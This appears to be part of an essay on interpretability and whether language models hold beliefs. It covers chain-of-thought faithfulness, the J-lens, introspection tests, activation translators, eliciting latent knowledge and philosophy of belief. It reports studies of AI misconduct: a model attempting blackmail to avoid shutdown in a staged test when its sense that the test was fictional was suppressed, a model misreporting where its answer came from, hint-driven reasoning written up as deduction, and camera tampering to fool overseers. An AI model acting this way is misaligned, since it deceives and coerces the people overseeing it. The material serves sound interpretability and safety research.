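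A model can follow a hint in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything down. But if a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers can carry out, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back, so a reader can see them too. The reader still won't know whether a "therefore" joins two lines because the model detected that one follows from the other, or because the second line looked like a natural continuation.

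Models can also do more and more without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An argument that written reasoning reflects one model's internal reasoning may therefore apply to fewer problems in the next model.

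### Adding 36 and 59

Most faithfulness tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can't establish what the model computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, using the same method that revealed the features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When this model added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, it used several paths in parallel. One estimated the total and another worked out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5, for example, would leave only 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school: 6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9.

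This explanation is a false report of what the model did, but it does justify the answer, because the school method proves that the sum is 95. The model resembles Ingrid, who had excellent evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous but based her belief on a black cat. Unlike Ingrid, though, the model used a sound method. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic for itself.

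The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is unfaithful. The researchers tested that kind of reasoning separately. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they judged the model's written reasoning faithful, because features for an intermediate step, computing the square root of 64, were active. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the written reasoning described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that the model had done one. When they also gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer, then wrote them as if it had deduced the answer from the problem.

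The researchers found a square root calculation but no cosine calculation. The second result is weaker evidence, because their method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts, and could have missed a cosine calculation that took place.

### Reasoning without words

Later work at Anthropic looked for reasoning that never reaches the page. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds the pattern of activations that makes a model more likely to say a given word at some later point. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it, for each layer ℓ, by

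J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position t would alter the final layer's activation at the same or a later position t′. E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts, which separates a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result to word scores the way the last layer does gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the space of patterns the lens can read the J-space.

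In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". It didn't write "spider", but "spider" appeared in the J-lens partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". They also told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

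The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted its contents, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The network evidently used information about the language to continue the passage that it didn't use to answer questions about the language. Information about whether a claim is known or guessed could be divided in the same way, affecting how a model phrases an answer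 but not what it says when asked whether it was guessing.

The J-space sometimes contains words with an epistemic meaning. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails suggesting it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model wrote anything. It never attempted blackmail in the ordinary test, but sometimes did when the researchers suppressed these and related patterns. A distinction between real and staged situations therefore seems to have influenced its behaviour, although suppressing several patterns at once could also have disrupted something else.

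The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which discards noisy groups of activations and recovers intermediate steps more reliably. Researchers could use it to check whether words such as "guess" or "remember" appear before answers that a model states with equal confidence.

### What models report about themselves

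A model can describe its own computation wrongly, as the addition example shows. Researchers have also tested whether models can ever describe it correctly for the right reason. In introspection experiments, they add the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. When they injected "lightning" into the J-space, Claude replied that the thought was about lightning.

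Naming the injected concept isn't very impressive, because adding a pattern for "lightning" makes a model more likely to say that word. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* explains that Lindsey was more interested in the model's ability to notice that a concept had been injected at all. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". In April 2026, Anthropic introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

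Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested reports about beliefs. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B questions with a misleading addition, such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York." The models reasoned in writing before answering. Meanwhile, the researchers copied activations from that reasoning into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. The dominance of a belief b during a piece of reasoning g is

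BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b),

where |g| is the number of positions, L is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the activation at position i and layer ℓ yields a mention of b and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one.

| Addition to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
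| False answer from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The false answer gained more from an encyclopedia than from Reddit, as expected if the measure reflects belief. But it gained most when the instructions told the model to defer to the user, and a model can do that without believing the user's claim. The measure may therefore track the answer the model is preparing to give. It may also partly reflect how often words appear in the written reasoning, since reasoning that keeps mentioning New York will tend to produce activations that yield "New York". The paper does not compare the measure with the written text, leaving that to future work.

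In another test, strengthening the losing answer by adding its activation to later positions moved the final probabilities in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases. Chance would be 50 per cent, and a case could count as a success even if the answer didn't change.

To test whether models could report these states, the researchers showed them 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 by how strongly one answer dominated, without explaining the labels. On new factual questions, Gemma chose the right label 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Llama was barely above chance.

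The wording may have helped the model, because a phrase like "According to Encyclopedia Britannica" tends to go with a more dominant false answer. To rule this out, the researchers kept the text fixed and injected an activation for the false answer. Gemma then labelled that answer "high" 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. So the labels depended on the model's internal state, but an injected "New York" might act much like another mention of New York in the question, and a model could respond to that without monitoring its beliefs. Choosing an unexplained number is also a much weaker ability than writing "I believe this" only when it is true.

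### Translating activations into English

If models can't reliably describe their own states, a second model might do it for them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation h into a text z, and the second tries to rebuild h from z alone. Training reduces the average value of

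‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Nobody has to supply a correct description, because a text scores well if it contains the information needed to rebuild the activation. The trained translators recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which misleadingly implied that the answer came from the tool. The translations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate tracing method confirmed this.

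The translations also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one translation included a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme or recurred across neighbouring words. The researchers could check claims about the text the model was reading, but they had no such check for claims about what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use translations to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate tools that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

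A translator that writes English could still describe a category that has no English name by using a phrase. Its training rewards any description that helps reconstruct the activation, so it could also reward a private code. But paraphrasing the translations or putting them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

The method is nevertheless biased towards familiar categories. The researchers trained the translator on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised it for drifting too far from readable language. It might therefore describe an unfamiliar distinction with the nearest common word. If a model had a single category for "according to this person, picture or story", the translator might write "belief" whenever the text was about a person. The 20 to 40 per cent of variation that the translator fails to recover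 could also matter more than its size suggests, because multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space, which is only a small part of a model's activity.

Researchers could test this by training a model to treat claims with exactly two independent sources differently from all others, then checking whether the translator describes that rule or just labels the claims "reliable". They could also subtract the rebuilt activation from the original and train a probe on the remainder. If the probe separated the two groups of claims but the translations didn't, the translator would have missed a distinction the model had learned.

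## Are human categories the right ones to look for?

In almost every experiment so far, researchers started with a human category, such as truth, belief or validity, and looked for it in a model. A search like this can find a rough match and miss a distinction that affects the model's behaviour more. How serious this problem is depends partly on what beliefs are and partly on how much models' concepts resemble ours.

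### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Chalmers argues that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Listing the concepts active in a model isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because it could be a goal, a belief or something the model is merely supposing.

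His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would take the facts about a model's computation and list its attitudes as they change. For a model playing chess, part of the log might read:

- Goal: win this game.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.

A complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, not the standing beliefs stored in the weights. The log could also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. These links would resemble the justifications in Doyle's truth maintenance system.

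Current tools do only parts of this. A probe detects only the claims it was trained to detect. A sparse autoencoder can find unexpected features, but most of them are concepts rather than claims. Chalmers describes a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that combines three probes. One finds names in a text, another finds countries, and the third finds which belong together, so the combined output can be "Greg lives in Italy". The method covers only a few kinds of statement and no goals. English translations of activations are more open-ended, but many of their details are false.

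To check a log, researchers also need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief about the queen rather than about something else. Philosophers call such a theory a psychosemantics. In 1974, David Lewis posed the problem by asking what an imaginary man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. On many theories, a state represents rain if it both carries information about rain and leads to behaviour that suits rain. Probes roughly test the first condition, and interventions test the second.

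In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) add that a representation must be able to be wrong. If a frog's neurons respond to flies and occasionally to bees, correlation alone suggests that they represent "fly or bee" and are therefore never wrong. Calling the response to a bee an error requires an account of what the neurons are for, usually based on the evolution or learning that selected them.

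This is a problem for truth directions. If training selected a direction because it helped to predict text, its function may be to track what people write. A state that marks a popular myth as "true" would then be working correctly. Millière and Buckner describe the reply that later training rewards factual accuracy and so can give internal states the function of representing the world. If so, a direction's meaning could change during training even if its position stayed the same.

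Chalmers's programme would face a serious problem if beliefs and goals couldn't be distinguished inside models. Suppose researchers found the state for "the door is locked" in an agent that controls a robot. If the state is a belief, strengthening it should make the robot take another route, whereas if it is a goal, strengthening it should make the robot go and lock the door. If every intervention produced both effects, labelling the state a belief or a goal would add a distinction that the agent lacked. Chalmers could then appeal to "generalized" attitudes, which he allows even a thermostat to have. But the more loosely these are defined, the less they support the view that human categories are the right ones. He also expects researchers to replace some of those categories with more precise ones.

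### Several interpretations of one agent

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a belief if attributing it helps to explain and predict what the system does. The belief doesn't need its own internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can predict the program by expecting discovered attacks, even if nothing inside it represents them. Similarly, "the model believes X" could be a good description even if every probe for X fails.

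The finding that a single number could predict a capable model's answers to many questions fits this view well. But prediction requires the answers to be somewhat stable. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act. According to Millière and Buckner, it finds strong evidence for the representations, but it is less clear that models have full beliefs because their answers change with the prompt.

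Attributing beliefs to a system is also hard without knowing its goals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food and safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. An assistant that agrees with a user's false claim may believe the claim and want to be accurate, or it may disbelieve the claim and want to please the user. Asking the same question without revealing the user's opinion would help distinguish these two explanations.

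A deeper objection, which goes back to W. V. Quine, is that incompatible interpretations might fit all the evidence. Decision theory provides an example. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella, and leaving it at home has a value of 0 whatever the weather. Here are two interpretations of the agent:

| | Credence in rain | Value of umbrella if it rains | Value of umbrella if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation A | 0.5 | 6 | −2 |
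| Interpretation B | 0.2 | 15 | −1.25 |

On A, the expected value of taking the umbrella is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. On B, it is 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. The same adjustment works for any option. If P(s) is the agent's credence in a state of the world s, and V(a, s) is the value of doing a in that state, replace them with Q(s) and

V′(a, s) = V(a, s) · P(s)/Q(s).

Every action has the same expected value whether we assign the agent credences P and values V or credences Q and values V′, because Q(s) · V′(a, s) = P(s) · V(a, s). We therefore cannot tell from the agent's choices which interpretation is right. Asking the agent for its credence helps only if we already assume that the agent wants to answer accurately.

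*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies the general objection to thought logging. If several sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there is no unique log to recover, and the output depends on the interpreter's prior choices. Defenders of thought logging would have to give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints.

Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes someone who realises at the office that they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom or on a flat surface. A log could record what all the good interpretations share, which is that the card is at home. Similarly, an agent using Reiter's default logic can choose to accept only what all its extensions have in common.

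The umbrella case is harder, but internal evidence could help. Suppose one state in the agent rises when clouds gather and doesn't change when getting wet becomes worse, and it rains on half the days when that state has its present value. That would be a good reason to prefer the interpretation that gives the agent a credence of 0.5 in rain. Davidson's interpreter could observe only behaviour, but AI researchers can inspect almost the whole computation, so the objection is weaker against a log that uses internal states.

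Chalmers also uses interpretationism without defending it. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he attributes "quasi-beliefs" to models. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a quasi-belief is exactly what an interpretationist would call a belief, but Chalmers stipulates this definition. Researchers can then ask what a model quasi-believes without first deciding whether it has a mind.

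The classic counterexample to interpretationism is Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. It would behave as if it had beliefs, but many people would deny that it had any. Language models differ from this machine because they produce text that wasn't in their training data. But if a model's consistent answers about a subject turned out to come from thousands of unrelated memorised responses, interpretationists would have to either accept that the model had beliefs about the subject or add a condition about internal workings to their theory.

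### What the model knows and what a person would think

Even if a model has something like beliefs, their contents may not match any claim a person would make. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made this problem prominent in AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. A planner chooses the actions whose predicted pictures look best to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras.

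In the standard example, a model predicts the picture from a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief hacks the camera, the model may have to represent the theft to predict the picture, but a person looking at the picture would see a diamond. People could train a "reporter", a second system that reads the model's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" They would train it on cases where they think they know the answer. Two kinds of reporter could do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the model represents, and a human simulator works out what a person looking at the picture would think.

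| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked | Stolen | Safe |

Training on examples like the last row would make the problem worse, because the human labelers would mark the diamond "safe". The probe that tracked Alice's opinions instead of the truth had the same fault on a smaller scale. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers can differ between two situations that look identical on camera. A human simulator would fail this test, but a reporter that responded to an irrelevant internal difference could pass it.

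*ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. A direct translator needs the model to have a concept that corresponds to "safe", and it may not have one. Epistemic categories raise the same problem. If a model tracks whether it recalled an answer, a reporter could translate "recalled" as "known". People would approve of most of the results, but the translation would be wrong whenever the model recalled a false answer, and people who also believed that answer wouldn't correct it.

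Researchers could measure how serious the problem is by training a reporter only on easy cases, then testing it on cases that fool most people but whose answers the researchers know. Consistent success across many subjects would suggest that models' concepts are close enough to ours for simple training to find the right translation. The lie detectors that did much worse on models trained to deny their beliefs suggest that such success will be hard to achieve.

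### Concepts that people lack

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input depends on some function of the machine. The definition covers familiar properties, such as whether the model refuses to answer, and unfamiliar ones, such as whether a particular neuron fires. A person has learned a concept if they can predict its value for new inputs. This test is useful because it doesn't require a name for the concept.

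The best-known example comes from chess. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Lisa Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters had not known these concepts but could learn them. The paper argues that understanding AI will require new words for concepts like these.

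AlphaZero shows that a machine can have useful concepts that people lack, but it is weak evidence about knowledge and belief in language models because it was not trained on human writing and its concepts concern a board game. A more epistemic example might be a feature that responds to claims many sources repeat but none explains. If people learned from examples to predict when the feature activates, and existing labels such as "known", "guessed" and "plausible" predicted it badly, the feature would be a good candidate for a new epistemic category.

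The case for non-human categories would be much weaker if human ones were enough to reproduce a model's behaviour. To test this, researchers could replace the part of an activation that encodes a claim's epistemic standing with a version rebuilt only from human labels, such as "true", "believed by Anna" and "inferred". If the model still reasoned as well on a wide range of tasks, any non-human distinctions in the original part would have made little difference.

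### Do models converge on human concepts?

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn from human writing, and they predict it better if they draw the same distinctions people do. The separate routers for belief and reality are what one would expect from this. But models also learn habits of speech that aren't part of the concepts themselves. For example, they learned that the word "thinks" hints at a false belief.

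A more general argument is that different systems converge because they are learning about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one learns from images and another from text. One way to measure this takes n images with captions, finds the k nearest neighbours of each image in one model's activations and of its caption in another's, and averages the overlap:

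S = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where N_X(i) is the set of neighbours of item i in model X. If k is 10 and each image shares three of its neighbours with its caption, S is 0.3.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. Longer activation vectors raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match scores higher by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled which caption went with which image, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Convergence then largely disappeared on measures of overall geometry, but models still matched in which items they placed near each other.

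*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between models extends beyond neighbours. The researchers compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images. For each model, they joined all the items into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects everything. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more.

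They then required the lengths of shared links to match as well. At one setting, a link whose length differed by 10 per cent between two models counted for 0.39 of a full match. Average alignment fell to 39 per cent of its previous level for neighbours and 35 per cent for the trees. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the requirement tightened, which is more informative than the fall in average alignment because a stricter measure is bound to give lower scores.

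The trees capture less global structure than they seem to. Each tree includes the shortest link from every item, so at least half of the tree's links join an item to its nearest neighbour. This partly explains why the tree scores and the neighbour scores were so strongly correlated (0.968).

Agreement about which pictures are similar is also very different from agreement about knowledge. A photograph can show a dog but not whether someone is justified in believing that there is one. And two models can resemble each other without resembling people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and three models gave for solving grid puzzles. People used words associated with the intended concept more often than the models did in 13 of 16 groups of puzzles, although some differences were small. Models may use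 a concept internally without mentioning it, but the result suggests that correct answers don't guarantee human concepts.

Researchers could separate the effect of human words from that of a shared world by training a model on text without words such as "believe", "know" and "in fact", but with many stories about people acting on mistakes. If separate routers for belief and reality still formed, the words would not be necessary for them to form. The convergence argument would be weaker if models' epistemic distinctions matched people's less closely as the models became more capable.

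### Does talk of belief mislead?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks that even a close match in behaviour can mislead. People ordinarily attribute beliefs to creatures that act in the world and can test their beliefs against it, whereas a bare language model only continues text. In 2023, he and his colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing the role of someone with beliefs. Their example is twenty questions, in which an honest human player keeps one object in mind throughout. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and then names an object that fits its answers. But if the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

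According to the role-play account, a model's statement "I have thought of something" should not be taken as a report of an internal state. But a good performance still needs an explanation, and a model playing Darwin has to use information about what he believed. The account would be wrong about the guessing game if researchers found the object in the model's activations before the first question, and replacing it with another object changed all the later answers to match. The original example also doesn't cover a model that commits to an object by writing it in its reasoning before the game starts.

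Even if the category of belief applies to language models, other human categories might not. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they think only by association. On one account they discuss, an inference follows a rule that applies to thoughts because of their form, regardless of their content. An association instead links particular thoughts, as "salt" brings "pepper" to mind, and is neither rational nor irrational. If they are right, a model's reasoning can't be judged as good or bad deduction.

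Their test is whether a step in thought responds to reasons or only to interventions that bypass reasons. Models often revise a conclusion when the prompt supplies evidence against it, so whether they pass depends largely on whether such a revision counts as responding to a reason. If a single internal mechanism carried out "if P then Q; P; so Q" equally well for familiar claims and for invented words, that would be hard to explain by association alone.

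Eliminativists doubt that the categories describe even people. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of what happens in people's heads, and a poor one. It explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and it has hardly improved since ancient Greece. He thought neuroscience might replace it, as chemistry replaced alchemy. If he is right, researchers who look for beliefs in language models are applying a failed theory of the brain. Chalmers replies that even if belief and desire are crude categories, it is hard to explain people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world.

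William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that if human brains work like a certain kind of neural network, people don't have beliefs as ordinarily understood. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items, so a person can lose one and keep the rest, and it makes sense to ask which belief caused an action. Ramsey and his colleagues trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. The network stored all of them in the same weights, and no separate part of it held the belief that dogs have fur.

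In language models, this argument fits standing beliefs better than active ones. The slot that held Anna's belief about the cup was separate enough for researchers to replace its contents and change the answer. Facts in the weights are harder to isolate. Chalmers describes an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, as someone with that belief would, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". People also recall some facts more easily in one direction than the other, so this failure alone doesn't settle whether the model has the belief. Eliminativists would have to concede more if researchers could reliably remove one standing belief from a model, along with everything that rested on it, and leave the others intact, as Doyle's system could.
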